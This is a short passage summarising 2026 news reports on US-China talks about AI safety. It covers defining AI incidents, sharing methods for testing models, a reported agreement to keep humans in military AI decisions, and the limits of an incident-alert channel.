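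In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu says the two governments have to define an incident, which could mean a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and decide who responds on each side. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

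The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most concrete result, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two governments described it differently. Bessent said both leaders had agreed to it, while the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

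The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had predicted this, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A channel for countries to alert each other to AI incidents needs far less trust than a treaty and could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But it would help only after an incident, and only if the country responsible had noticed it.
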